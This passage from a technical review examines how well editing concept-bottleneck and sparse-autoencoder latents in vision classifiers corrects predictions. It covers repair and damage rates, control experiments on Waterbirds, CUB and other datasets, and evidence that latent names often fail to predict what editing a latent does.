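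Rao and colleagues also did not test edits to the concepts of individual images, so their experiment does not measure how often people would notice a wrong prediction or what they would choose to change.

### Later versions of the test

Later work has used Waterbirds to test other edits, though none of the following experiments repeats Rao and colleagues' procedure on a sparse-autoencoder bottleneck.

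The closest work in its use of sparse latents is *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* by Chen, Li and Peng (2026). They edited concepts inside a CLIP vision transformer whose final features fed a linear classifier. A program identified the concepts that mattered for training images with water backgrounds and those that mattered for training images with land backgrounds. It kept the concepts on both lists, on the assumption that they described birds, and set the rest to their average values. For comparison, they also removed land-related words such as "bamboo" and "forest" by hand from SpLiCE, which describes an image as a sparse combination of words.

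| Edit | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Sparse autoencoder, automatic choice | 99% | 53% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder, automatic choice | 97% | 56% |
| SpLiCE, words chosen by hand | 97% | 60% |
| Cross-layer transcoder, automatic choice | 95% | 71% |
| Random active concepts | 100% | 22% |

A cross-layer transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the computations of a network's layers instead of reconstructing one layer's activations. It did best here, while the two autoencoders gained only 5 and 8 points, compared with nearly 14 for waterbirds on land in Rao and colleagues' experiment. We can conclude little from this difference about the value of choosing by name, because the experiments also differed in the vision model, the place of the edit and the selection rule.

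The random edit made the model better on landbirds and much worse on waterbirds, so it must have shifted predictions towards Landbird. An edit that happened to shift predictions towards Waterbird would look like a success in this table. Accuracy on landbirds on water would reveal such a shift, but Chen and colleagues report only the two groups shown.

The same problem appears in a bottleneck whose concept scores are CLIP similarities. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) followed Rao and colleagues' design with a nonlinear head that sums a separate curve for each concept. They sorted the concepts by hand, counting "gull-like body" as a bird concept and "harbor", "lake" and "tree" as background. They also counted "lacelike", "matted" and "porous" as background, although these words could equally describe feathers.

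| Test images | No edit | Background concepts removed | Retrained on bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 58.0% | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 34.9% | 11.7% | 41.3% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 89.3% | 36.1% | 82.7% |

Removing the background concepts made the model predict Landbird for almost everything. Retraining on the same bird concepts improved both mismatched groups, so those concepts did contain useful evidence, and the failure came from removing the others without refitting the head. Bénard and colleagues attribute the failure to poor calibration. This probably arises because setting a concept's contribution to zero treats the concept as being at its lowest level in the training set, which its similarity score seldom reaches. The head's constant terms were fitted to concepts that are nearly always partly active,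 and they stay unchanged after the removal. DN-CBM has no constant term, and its latents are often exactly zero during training, so it is less vulnerable to this kind of shift.

Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging this edit, because it doesn't show that the edited model misses most waterbirds. Bénard and colleagues report a fall from 70.4% to 61.4% in the plain average of the four groups. Weighted by the number of images in each group of the standard test set, accuracy would rise from about 75% to 82%, because most of the images show landbirds.

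The reported result for an ordinary linear head looks like an error. After the same edit, it supposedly got every bird on a matching background right and every other bird wrong. The paper describes this as a trivial classifier with no useful signal left, but a classifier without signal would give every image the same answer and get one whole class right. The reported pattern would require perfect detection of the background, which is implausible right after an edit that removed the background concepts.

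Some vision models may be unsuitable for this test. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped its Waterbirds measure because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did not seem to have learned the background shortcut. An edit cannot remove a dependence that the classifier never had, so a small gain on such a model would not be evidence against the concept names.

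Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) include Waterbirds in *SwordBench*, a benchmark that also measures collateral damage, which is harm to images that lack the removed concept. They remove a concept by subtracting its direction from CLIP's final image vector, and some of their directions come from sparse autoencoders. The equivalent measure for DN-CBM would be the number of forest pictures that the model starts to misclassify when someone zeroes "beach". This number can't be calculated from Rao and colleagues' figures, because their edit removed the land and water concepts together.

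## Measuring how often edits change predictions as the names imply

The Waterbirds figures leave out how many correct predictions the edit spoiled, and that number matters as much as the number of mistakes it corrected. Let $a$ now stand for a model's accuracy before any edit. The repair rate $r$ is the share of wrong predictions that an edit makes right, and the damage rate $d$ is the share of right predictions that it makes wrong. Accuracy after the edit is then

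$$a' = a + r(1-a) - d\,a$$

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. An edit that repairs 40% of its errors adds 4 percentage points to its accuracy, but if the same edit damages 5% of the correct predictions, it removes 4.5 points, for a net loss of 0.5. Accuracy rises only if $r/d$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$, where $r$ is the fraction of errors repaired, $d$ is the fraction of correct predictions damaged, and $a$ is the accuracy before the edit. This threshold is 9 for the model above and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time, so at the same repair rate, an edit to a more accurate model must do less damage to be worthwhile.

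### Designing a fair test

Both rates depend on which images a person edits. Someone who edits half of the wrong predictions and repairs 60% of those has a repair rate of 30%, and a person who edits only wrong predictions does no damage. But anyone who can recognize the right class from the picture could type it in instead of editing concepts. Editing concepts is most useful to a person who can judge the concepts better than the class, such as a beginner who sees that a bird's bill is orange but doesn't know the species. A fair test therefore gives people a mixture of right and wrong predictions and hides the true class.

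A high repair rate can also come from edits unrelated to the picture. With two classes, any edit that changes a wrong prediction repairs it. Wrong predictions also tend to have smaller margins than correct ones, so a meaningless change to the latents will usually flip a larger share of errors than of correct predictions. Its repair rate will then exceed its damage rate, as a good edit's would.

To test the names, one can compare the direction of each change with the direction a person expects. Before seeing any weights, the person reads the name "beach" and writes down that setting it to zero should lower Waterbird's score relative to Landbird's. Let $e_t$ be the expected direction for edit $t$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and let $m_t$ and $m'_t$ be the margin between the two classes before and after the edit. Over $T$ edits,

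$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(m'_t - m_t) = e_t\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the directions match and 0 if they don't. Guessing would give about one half. Margins suit this measure better than predictions do, because they can move even when no prediction flips, as in Sharma's aircraft experiment.

By the flip rule, setting a latent to zero in front of a linear head moves the margin between two classes in the same direction for every image that activates the latent. A thousand beach photographs would therefore give only one independent observation of "beach" for that pair of classes, so the test needs many latents and many pairs of classes. A wrongly named latent can also pass the test. For example, a latent named "beach" that responds to open sky may well support Waterbird too, in which case it would pass.

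Four controls help to separate the effect of the names from other reasons why an edit might succeed.

| Control | What the tester does | What it means if the control does as well as the real edit |
|---|---|---|
| Random latents | Edits the same number of active latents, drawn at random from those with similar contributions | Any change of this size would have worked |
| Shuffled names | Swaps the names among the active latents before a person chooses | The names did not guide the choice |
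| Wrong target | Applies the same rule in favour of an incorrect class | The edit can produce whichever class the tester wants |
| Model's own answers | Corrects nothing, but puts the model's own values into the form that corrections take | The form of the edit changes predictions, whatever its content |

In the shuffled-name control, more names will fail to fit the picture, so people will reject more of them. The comparison is fair only if both groups make the same number of edits.

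### Repair and damage in a bottleneck with labelled concepts

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports both rates for ImageNet and for CUB, the bird photographs Koh and colleagues used. The model has no sparse autoencoder. Its concepts are phrases that a language model wrote for each class, 4,751 in total for ImageNet and 370 for CUB. One trained layer turns CLIP's image vector into a value for each phrase, and another does the same for the text vector of a class name. To score a class, the model scales both sets of values to a standard length, multiplies them phrase by phrase and adds the five largest products.

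The concept labels came from OWLv2, an object detector that accepts text prompts. For each training image, the researchers prompted the detector with the phrases written for that image's true class and marked a phrase as present if the detector found it. In the editing test, a program changed each test image's concept values according to its labels, so no person chose the edits. The main edit adds a fixed amount to every concept labelled as present. At a full step, this amount is the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept values.

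| Edit | ImageNet: repaired | Damaged | Accuracy | CUB: repaired | Damaged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.74% | – | – | 76.46% |
| Add half a step | 41.08% | 2.67% | 87.06% | 60.67% | 9.92% | 83.16% |
| Add one step | 51.06% | 7.80% | 84.69% | 61.12% | 17.82% | 77.22% |
| Add two steps | 52.81% | 17.28% | 77.26% | 59.43% | 24.46% | 71.74% |
| Set all other concepts to zero | 26.96% | 43.96% | 50.73% | 12.03% | 35.04% | 52.50% |
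| Replace all values with the labels (0 or 1) | 45.71% | 49.76% | 49.41% | 54.44% | 40.07% | 58.64% |

On ImageNet, the half step corrected about 3,750 of 9,130 errors and spoiled about 1,090 of 40,870 correct predictions. Larger steps corrected more errors but spoiled far more correct predictions. Two full steps had the highest repair rate but lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points. Their repair rate was only about three times their damage rate, and at this level of accuracy it must be about 4.5 times as high to keep accuracy from falling. The researchers singled out the half step after comparing edits on the test images, so its advantage is probably somewhat overstated.

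Setting the unlabelled concepts to zero is the edit closest to the removals people would make in a sparse-autoencoder bottleneck, and it performed badly. But an unlabelled concept may still be present in the image, because the detector searched only for concepts in its prompts. When people checked a sample of the strongly active unlabelled concepts, they judged 72.9% to be visible. The edit therefore removed a lot of true evidence at once. A person who zeroes one concept after looking at the image should do much less harm.

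For the shuffled-label control, the researchers permuted the concepts but kept the number of positive labels per image and the overall frequencies the same. Raising these mismatched concepts by half a step gave 81.08% accuracy on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB. Accuracy with the real labels was 6 points higher on ImageNet and almost 30 points higher on CUB, so it clearly matters which concepts the program raises.

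It is less clear why the real labels matter. They describe what is in the picture, but they may also reveal the correct class, because the detector's prompts came from that class's list. Shuffling destroys both kinds of information. The researchers do not say explicitly how they labelled the test images, but one of their other checks requires a list of prompted concepts for each image. When they removed every concept outside that list and raised none, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly as much as with the half step. They present this check as a diagnosis of the model, since it cannot be used without the annotations.

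The same removal did not help a second version of the model, which was trained to ignore unprompted concepts instead of treating them as absent. Its score fell slightly, from 81.44% to 80.86%. Even so, the 41% repair rate probably depends partly on using the correct class. A useful control would prompt the detector with the list for the predicted class or the runner-up, and raise whatever concepts it found. If those edits moved predictions towards the runner-up just as often, the repair rate would be weak evidence that the edits correct mistakes.

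A smaller example from the same work relies on a person's judgement. The model confused barber chairs with barbershops, partly because the concept "a customer" counted more towards "barbershop". The researchers gave the concept the same value for both classes, which corrected five predictions in a set of 100 images and made two correct ones wrong. Customers appear in pictures of both classes, so the edit is easy to defend without looking at any particular image. However, seven changed predictions are too few to establish a rate.

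### Choosing edits with the correct class in hand

An edit is circular when a person or program uses the correct answer to choose it. If the tester raises a concept because it favours the correct class, accuracy is almost guaranteed to rise whatever the picture contains, and the rise measures how easily edits can change the classifier's prediction.

Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran a clear test of this kind in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, though without a sparse autoencoder. Their model has a multimodal language model write several captions for each image, removes class names from them, and classifies the image from the text alone. To find concepts, they deleted phrases from the captions of correctly classified training images and measured how far the true class's score fell. They then grouped similar phrases and ranked each class's groups by the total fall in score.

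For the editing test, Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset and added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to every caption.

| Dataset | Before | After | Lowest possible repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 60.6% | 72.8% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% | 34% |
| CUB | 41.7% | 55.5% | 24% |

They call this human intervention, but no person looked at the images. The added phrase need not describe anything visible in the image, and the classifier already associated it with the correct class. They did not try adding the top phrase of a wrong class, and doing so might have raised that class's score just as much.

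The last column comes from setting $d$ to zero in the accuracy identity, because Cagliyan and colleagues report no damage rate. The true repair rates are probably close to these minimums, since a phrase that favours the correct class should seldom spoil a correct prediction. If so, roughly two thirds or more of the errors remained even though the edit was based on the correct class. One phrase in a caption of several sentences may have too little effect on the prediction. The gains that He and colleagues report with Chat-CBM are circular in the same way, because the language model that chose the edits had access to the correct class.

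Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Concepts in Motion*, come closer to correction by hand. Their video classifier, MoTIF, splits each video into short windows and scores every window on a list of phrases by comparing CLIP-style image and text vectors. For a video of a person applying lipstick, it predicted "shaving beard". The concept "barber chair" was active because the person was seated. Setting that concept to zero, an edit a viewer could justify from the video alone, corrected the prediction.

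Knab and colleagues measured how often such edits work on 30 misclassified videos from each of two datasets, Breakfast (people preparing food) and HMDB51 (51 everyday actions). They manually changed up to four concepts, either throughout the video or only in individual windows.

| Concepts changed | Breakfast, whole video | Breakfast, single windows | HMDB51, whole video | HMDB51, single windows |
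|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% | 47% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 10% | 60% | 23% |
| 3 | 57% | 17% | 70% | 27% |
| 4 | 80% | 20% | 83% | 30% |

These repair rates are high, but the videos were favourable cases. The correct class was always among the model's five highest-scoring classes, so many of the errors may have been near misses. The samples are also small, so 24 repairs in 30 videos is compatible with a true rate between about 63% and 90%. The tests could not measure a damage rate because every video started out misclassified. The editors were also not blind to the correct class, since they had selected the videos by comparing it with the prediction.

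Knab and colleagues compared edits with random ones only when the edits were meant to break predictions. Zeroing the four most influential concepts left 2.8% of Breakfast predictions unchanged, while zeroing four random concepts left 90.9% unchanged. On HMDB51, the figures were 14.2% and 92.6%. Random edits change few predictions, and only some of those changes would be repairs, so chance is unlikely to explain a repair rate of 80%. But the editors could have reached that rate by following the concepts' contributions, without using what the phrases mean.

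### Edits that are supposed to do harm

When a model learns its concepts without labels, nobody can look up their correct values. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, faced this problem with LCBM, an image classifier that learns its own on/off concepts. LCBM resembles a sparse autoencoder, though it isn't one, because it learns concepts partly by reconstructing images, and people have to work out what the concepts mean afterwards.

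Their solution was to make random edits and expect accuracy to fall. They flipped each concept between on and off with a given probability, which they raised step by step. LCBM generally lost at least as much accuracy as the other unsupervised models, especially on CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet. On a task that separates even from odd digits, its accuracy fell only to 50%, the level of guessing.

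A large fall in accuracy confirms that the classifier depends on its concepts. If accuracy had stayed the same, there would be no point in letting people edit them. But relabelling every concept at random would not change the result, so the test provides no evidence about the names. The same is true of Knab and colleagues' attempts to break predictions, and of any test that chooses its edits by contribution alone.

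### When correct values make predictions worse

The opposite approach is to supply the correct concept values and see whether accuracy rises, which it does not always do. In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment on CUB with three bottlenecks, replacing up to 110 predicted concepts with their annotated values. They tried a random order and several of the rankings that Shin and colleagues had compared. Only their own model, SL-CBM, became more accurate; they had trained it to tie each concept to a region of the image. A post-hoc bottleneck of the kind that Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced and a CLIP-based model called CSS both became less accurate.

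Zhang and colleagues conclude that corrections can do harm when a model has not learned its concepts faithfully. The concept accuracies fit this explanation, at 83.7% for SL-CBM, 69.4% for the post-hoc model and 59.2% for CSS. The scale of the concept values may also have contributed. A post-hoc bottleneck computes these values by projecting image features onto concept vectors, so a 1 from the annotations need not correspond to "present" for its head. Sparse-autoencoder latents have the same problem whenever a person tries to add a concept.

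High concept accuracy may not be enough either. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2026) trained three bottlenecks on CUB with almost identical concept accuracies, between 90.6% and 91.5%. The models differed much more in whether the internal features supporting a concept formed one coherent group. Their scores for this ranged from 0.36 to 0.62, each from a single training run. The researchers associate higher scores with a stronger response to concept corrections.

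It is hard to find out why a correction fails on a real dataset, because the annotations may be wrong or incomplete. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an invented task. The images show cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, and a known rule links body parts to type. The task suits concept editing well because a person can see whether a robot has knees but cannot easily tell a Glorp from a Drent.

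The table shows the accuracy of standard concept bottlenecks before and after a program supplied correct values for the concepts the model was uncertain about. Each figure is an average over ten training runs. The last three rows are for a bottleneck designed for data without human concept labels.

| Source of the concepts | No edits | Up to one concept | Up to three | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
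| The true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| What annotators would list from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with CLIP supplying the labels | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |
| Phrases from a language model | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.6% | 68.4% |

An ordinary network with no concepts reached 88% accuracy. Corrections raised the bottleneck model's accuracy above that level only when its concepts came from the true rule. The annotators' list covered six of the ten foot shapes, so no edit could supply the other four, which appeared on 40% of the test robots. With every listed concept corrected, the model was right on 77% of those robots and 92% of the rest.

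The falls in the last three rows are more surprising, because the program supplied the truth. Skirzyński and colleagues explained them with the control that uses the model's own answers, in which they rounded each predicted concept probability to 0 or 1 and fed it back as if it were a correction. Rounding changed no answer from "present" to "absent" or the reverse, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had been relying on information in the exact probabilities, which is a form of leakage, and any correction erased it. With concepts from the true rule or the annotators' list, true values helped more than the model's own rounded answers. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same kind of fall on two real datasets.

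Sparse-autoencoder bottlenecks also rely on exact activations and automatic names, so they could suffer in the same way. However, setting one latent to zero leaves the others at their exact values, and the head often received zeros during training. Replacing an activation with a "typical" value is riskier. An easy check is to give an active latent its typical value on images where the concept is present. If accuracy falls, the form of the edit is causing harm, even though the edit still marks the concept as present.

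### How much depends on the person

People make mistakes about concepts. In their robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. With concepts from the true rule, one correction from this expert raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%. Letting the expert correct every uncertain concept raised it only to 86.0%, because the additional answers introduced errors. Limiting the number of edits can therefore help when the editor is fallible.

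Skirzyński and colleagues also had a language model make the corrections from the images. Like the simulated expert, it was right about 80% of the concepts, but it recovered only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the expert recovered 42%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, and it did no better there than guessing. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the language model recovered more of the gain than the expert. A person's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the repair rate, which depends on their accuracy on the concepts that the bottleneck model gets wrong.

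Knees are also an example of how a sensible-looking change to the model's head can make later editing less useful. The concept detector was no better than chance at finding knees, so a constraint that set their weight to zero made the model more accurate before any edits. But correcting the concept could then no longer change the prediction, and the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to between 1 and 2. A sparsity penalty could have a similar effect in a sparse-autoencoder bottleneck if it removes concepts that are informative but poorly detected.

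Repair rates also ignore the time that people spend. Skirzyński and colleagues included it in a second task, in which a model checks whether Sudoku boards are valid and passes uncertain cases to a person. The person can verify some of the board's 27 rules instead of checking everything. Their measure is

$$\text{work saved} = \text{share of boards decided} - \text{average share of rules checked by a person}$$

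and the model had to be right on 99% of the boards it decided. On low-resolution images, a standard bottleneck decided 70.6% of boards when people verified up to three rules per uncertain board, and 88.5% when they verified all of them. The work saved was 66.6% in both cases, because the extra checking cost as much as it gained. For latents, the equivalent cost is the number of names a person reads before finding one worth changing.

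### The missing trial with sparse-autoencoder latents

The closest direct test of whether editing latents corrects errors used a language model that had missed 79 medical hazards. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) raised 20 hazard-related latents in the model. The edits corrected none of the misses and reversed none of 65 correct detections. Editing random latents gave the same result. However, the autoencoder was trained on only 400 cases.

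None of these experiments had people correct sparse-autoencoder latents image by image. Rao and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, which removed concepts from every image at once, didn't either, and nor did the in-network edits by Sharma and by Joseph and colleagues. These studies therefore provide no repair or damage rate for such corrections, though a trial of this kind may exist elsewhere. The 41% and 61% repair rates from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* can't be used instead, because a program raised labelled concepts there, whereas a person working with latents would mostly set doubtful ones to zero.

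Such a trial would not take long, but it would need many correctly classified images. If people edited 100 of them and spoiled none of the predictions, the true damage rate could still be as high as 3%. For a model with 90% accuracy, that rate would lower accuracy by 2.7 points, enough to cancel the gain from repairing 27% of its errors. With 1,000 images and no damage, the upper limit falls to about 0.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds to check eight concepts. At that speed, 1,000 images would take just under five hours, which several people could share.

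## Edits that fail because the latent has the wrong name

Most naming methods rely on the images that activate a latent most strongly, or on its decoder direction. A name can fit those well even if changing the latent has a different effect from the one the name suggests.

For an in-network edit, a short calculation shows where the gap comes from. Let $a$ again be the vision model's activation vector, and let $F$ be the margin between two classes. Removing latent $j$ subtracts $z_j d_j$ from $a$. If that is a small change, the margin moves by about

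$$F(a - z_j d_j) - F(a) \approx -\,z_j\,\big(d_j \cdot \nabla F(a)\big)$$

A name describes when $z_j$ is large. The factor in brackets measures how strongly the margin responds to a push along the decoder direction. It depends on the layers after the edit, so you can't infer it from the top images. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) averages this kind of quantity over many prompts in language models. A latent with a stronger statistical link to a concept can have a weaker effect when edited.

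In a bottleneck, the difference between the latent's two class weights replaces the bracketed factor, and anyone can look up those weights. Names still matter because the model learned the weights from every image that activated the latent, including images nobody looked at when naming it.

### Names that are too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires only on the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet".

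| Name | Active pictures that fit the name | Pictures fitting the name that are active | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Someone who looks only at the pictures that activate the unit can't tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the better name, because the first column of percentages is the same for both. Rao and colleagues' user study had this limitation, since participants saw only strongly activating images.

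Oikarinen and colleagues tested which measures of name quality can detect the problem. They took correct concept labels and added random false ones until each concept covered twice as many inputs, which should lower the score on a good measure. The score based on top images never fell, while correlation and the Jaccard index fell for over 99% of units.

A name that is too broad can hide a faulty activation. Suppose a latent named "bird" responds to gulls and fires by mistake on a sparrow. The name fits the picture, so a person leaves the latent alone, even though it adds evidence for Waterbird. A name that is too narrow causes the opposite mistake. If a latent that responds to pets is named "dog", someone checking a picture of a cat will set it to zero and remove good evidence.

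### Names for things that merely appear alongside

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of describing latents in the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two models that answer questions about pictures. In the first, the model described what the five images that most strongly activated the latent had in common. In the second, the researchers gave the model a blank white image, added the latent's decoder direction to the encoder's activations, and had the model describe what the image seemed to show. For one latent, the first method gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The second described a dense cluster of thin branches with berries and did not mention a bird.

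The researchers then examined the 300 latents whose two descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active parts of the images. When the top images carried an activation heatmap, the first method described an animal for 42% to 48% of these latents, although steering pointed to the background. When they hid every inactive patch instead, the figure fell to between 6% and 8%. The rate for all latents is probably much lower, because these 300 were chosen for their disagreement. The comparison also treats the steering description as correct.

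On a task like Waterbirds, a wrong name would undermine the edit. A person who keeps only the latents with bird names would also keep a latent for branches if it were named "bird". This is one way the background could have kept some influence on DN-CBM after Rao and colleagues' edit.

Hiding the inactive patches does not always help people name a latent correctly, because a transformer mixes information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP latent that they call "despair". It activated most strongly on a patch of floor, but they traced that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The latent fired only when the pills appeared with a frowning face. Someone who saw just the active patch might have named the latent "floor" and removed it as irrelevant background.

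Han and colleagues inspected 100 latents by hand in each layer. Around layer 22, about 14% activated most strongly away from the evidence that caused the activation. Such latents were scarce before layer 9. Judging these cases is subjective, but the trend fits the way later layers combine information from the whole image.

Two properties can also occupy the same pixels. *From Activation to Intervention* describes a latent from a bird dataset whose top images suggested that it detected pale tail feathers. The same images also fit a latent for the tail's pose or for birds in flight. Raising the latent and decoding the result into an image made the tail whiter, which favours colour over pose.

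### Latents with no coherent meaning

Some units have no single correct name. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in a ResNet-50 classifier that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A method that names neurons from the images that activate them most would call it something like "snow". If it then fired on a dog in a garden, a person would see no snow and set it to zero, which would look like a sensible correction but remove evidence of the dog.

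Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much of a neuron's influence comes from the images that activate it most. They zeroed one neuron at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every ImageNet validation image.

| Images, starting with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

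The figures for sparse latents should be less extreme, because zeroing a latent changes nothing on the many images where it is already off. If a latent is active on 1% of images, the top 0.2% make up a fifth of the images that zeroing it can change. Most of the effect could still come from images the naming method never used.

Other latents have no easily described effect. Joseph and colleagues suggest several reasons why steering a latent might barely change CLIP's word probabilities or spread them over hundreds of words. The latent may not matter to CLIP's output, it may work only in combination with others, or the vocabulary may lack the right word. A better name would help only in the last case.

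### How often names and effects disagree

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, scored all 65,536 latents of an autoencoder trained on layer 22 of a CLIP model. One score measures how well a latent's name fits its activations, and the other measures how well the name predicts the effect of raising the latent.

The first score, interpretability, comes from CLIP-Dissect, the method used to name the neurons in Rao and colleagues' user study. Across a set of images, it compares the latent's activations with CLIP's ratings of how well each image matches each concept on a list of 1,197. The concept whose ratings best match the activations becomes the latent's name, and the strength of that match is the score.

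The second score, steerability, uses LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. Kulkarni and colleagues gave LLaVA a blank white image, set one latent to a high value at every position in the image, decoded the result, and asked what the image showed, in exactly one word. Steerability is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of LLaVA's answer and the latent's name, which come from a separate text-embedding model.

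They counted a score as high if it was above the average for all latents.

| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

About 81% of latents were therefore low on at least one measure. Using the average as the cut-off exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many latents will fall below it however good the autoencoder is. When Kulkarni and colleagues lowered the steerability cut-off to the average for CLIP's own neurons, the share of latents high on both measures rose from 19% to 29%.

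The two scores were only weakly related at both cut-offs. With the original cut-off, 49% of the latents with high interpretability also had high steerability, compared with 41% of those with low interpretability. With the lower cut-off, the figures were 75% and 71%. Knowing that a name fitted a latent's activations barely helped predict whether raising the latent would produce the named concept.

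Some mismatches are easy to understand. A latent named "plant" made LLaVA answer "fruit", so the name may have been too broad. One named "file cabinet" produced "fax", perhaps because offices contain both. It is harder to see why "rubble" produced "shadow". For another latent, the name and the answer were both "dishwasher".

The short list of concepts probably caused some of these errors. The autoencoder's latents shared only 1,153 names, or about 57 latents per name, so many names had to be broad. CLIP-Dissect's score may also penalize broad names too little. In Oikarinen and colleagues' test with false labels, a score of the same type fell for only 59% of real units, although it did better in simulations.

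A latent can have low steerability because it does nothing or because it strongly promotes something other than what its name describes. In both cases, the answer is far from the name. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the latents with high interpretability and low steerability as having limited influence on the output, but some of them may have a strong influence and the wrong name.

Steering generated text also differs from changing a class prediction. The LLaVA test uses a blank image, raises one latent to an extreme value, and lets the language model answer with any word. Someone correcting a classifier usually sets an active latent to zero for a real photograph, and only the margin between a few classes matters. A latent could therefore fail the LLaVA test and still determine which of two classes is predicted, or pass it and have no effect on the prediction because it supports both classes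 equally.

Steerability did not carry over from one generative model to another. For 1,329 concepts that Kulkarni and colleagues had added to the autoencoders for both LLaVA and UnCLIP, an image generator, the correlation between the two sets of steerability scores was 0.06. The two systems use different CLIP models and layers, which may account for part of this. The 81% is therefore good evidence that a latent's name often doesn't match its effect, but it is not an estimate of how often a class correction would fail.

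### Predicting activations from an explanation

*From Activation to Intervention* tested explanations in a way closer to what a person does when checking a concept list. The researchers trained autoencoders on patch activations from two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, for each of four datasets: NABirds, CUB, a collection of car models, and ImageNet. For each combination of vision model and dataset, they excluded latents that fired often on backgrounds, drew 1,000 of the rest at random, and found five pairs of test images per latent. The two images in a pair looked alike overall, but the latent's activation in one was less than 15% of its activation in the other.

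An evaluator, the multimodal model GPT-5.6-Terra, received an explanation of the latent and had to pick which of two images activated it more, so guessing would be right half the time. Some explanations included reconstructions, which are images decoded after lowering and raising the latent. The same model wrote the one-sentence descriptions after looking at the images that most activated the latent. The table gives the evaluator's accuracy for latents in DINOv3.

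| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The evaluator would reach 62.8% accuracy by knowing the answer for about a quarter of the pairs and guessing the rest. On ImageNet, the description helped nearly twice as much, equivalent to knowing the answer for about half of the pairs.

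A person correcting a prediction faces much the same task. They read a latent's name, look at the picture and decide whether the latent should be active. If descriptions of bird latents are this uninformative, a person working from names will often zero a latent that was right or leave one that was wrong. The test is hard because the paired images look alike, but the species that a bird classifier is most likely to confuse also look alike. DN-CBM's single-word names would probably do worse than a full sentence. However, the evaluator was a model, and an experienced birdwatcher might learn more from the same description.

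The reconstructions helped a little where the differences between images were small. On the two bird datasets and the car dataset, they raised the evaluator's accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points over top- and low-activation images alone. On ImageNet, they lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, or by 3.3 points when the evaluator had no low-activation images. With 5,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the smaller fall could be chance, but the larger one probably isn't. For SigLIP 2, the reconstructions raised accuracy slightly on all four datasets.

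One plausible reason is that top images already make a coarse concept fairly clear, so a reconstruction adds little and its errors can mislead. Seeing what the edit changes is more useful for finer distinctions, such as between a white tail and a raised one.

### Checking a name before relying on it

Low-activation images are the easiest check, since they require no image decoder, and one of the most useful. On NABirds, adding them to the top images raised the evaluator's accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 1.9 points for reconstructions. The best ones clearly show the named thing but leave the latent at zero. If half of all beach photographs fail to activate "beach", the latent probably responds to a particular kind of beach or to something that often appears on one.

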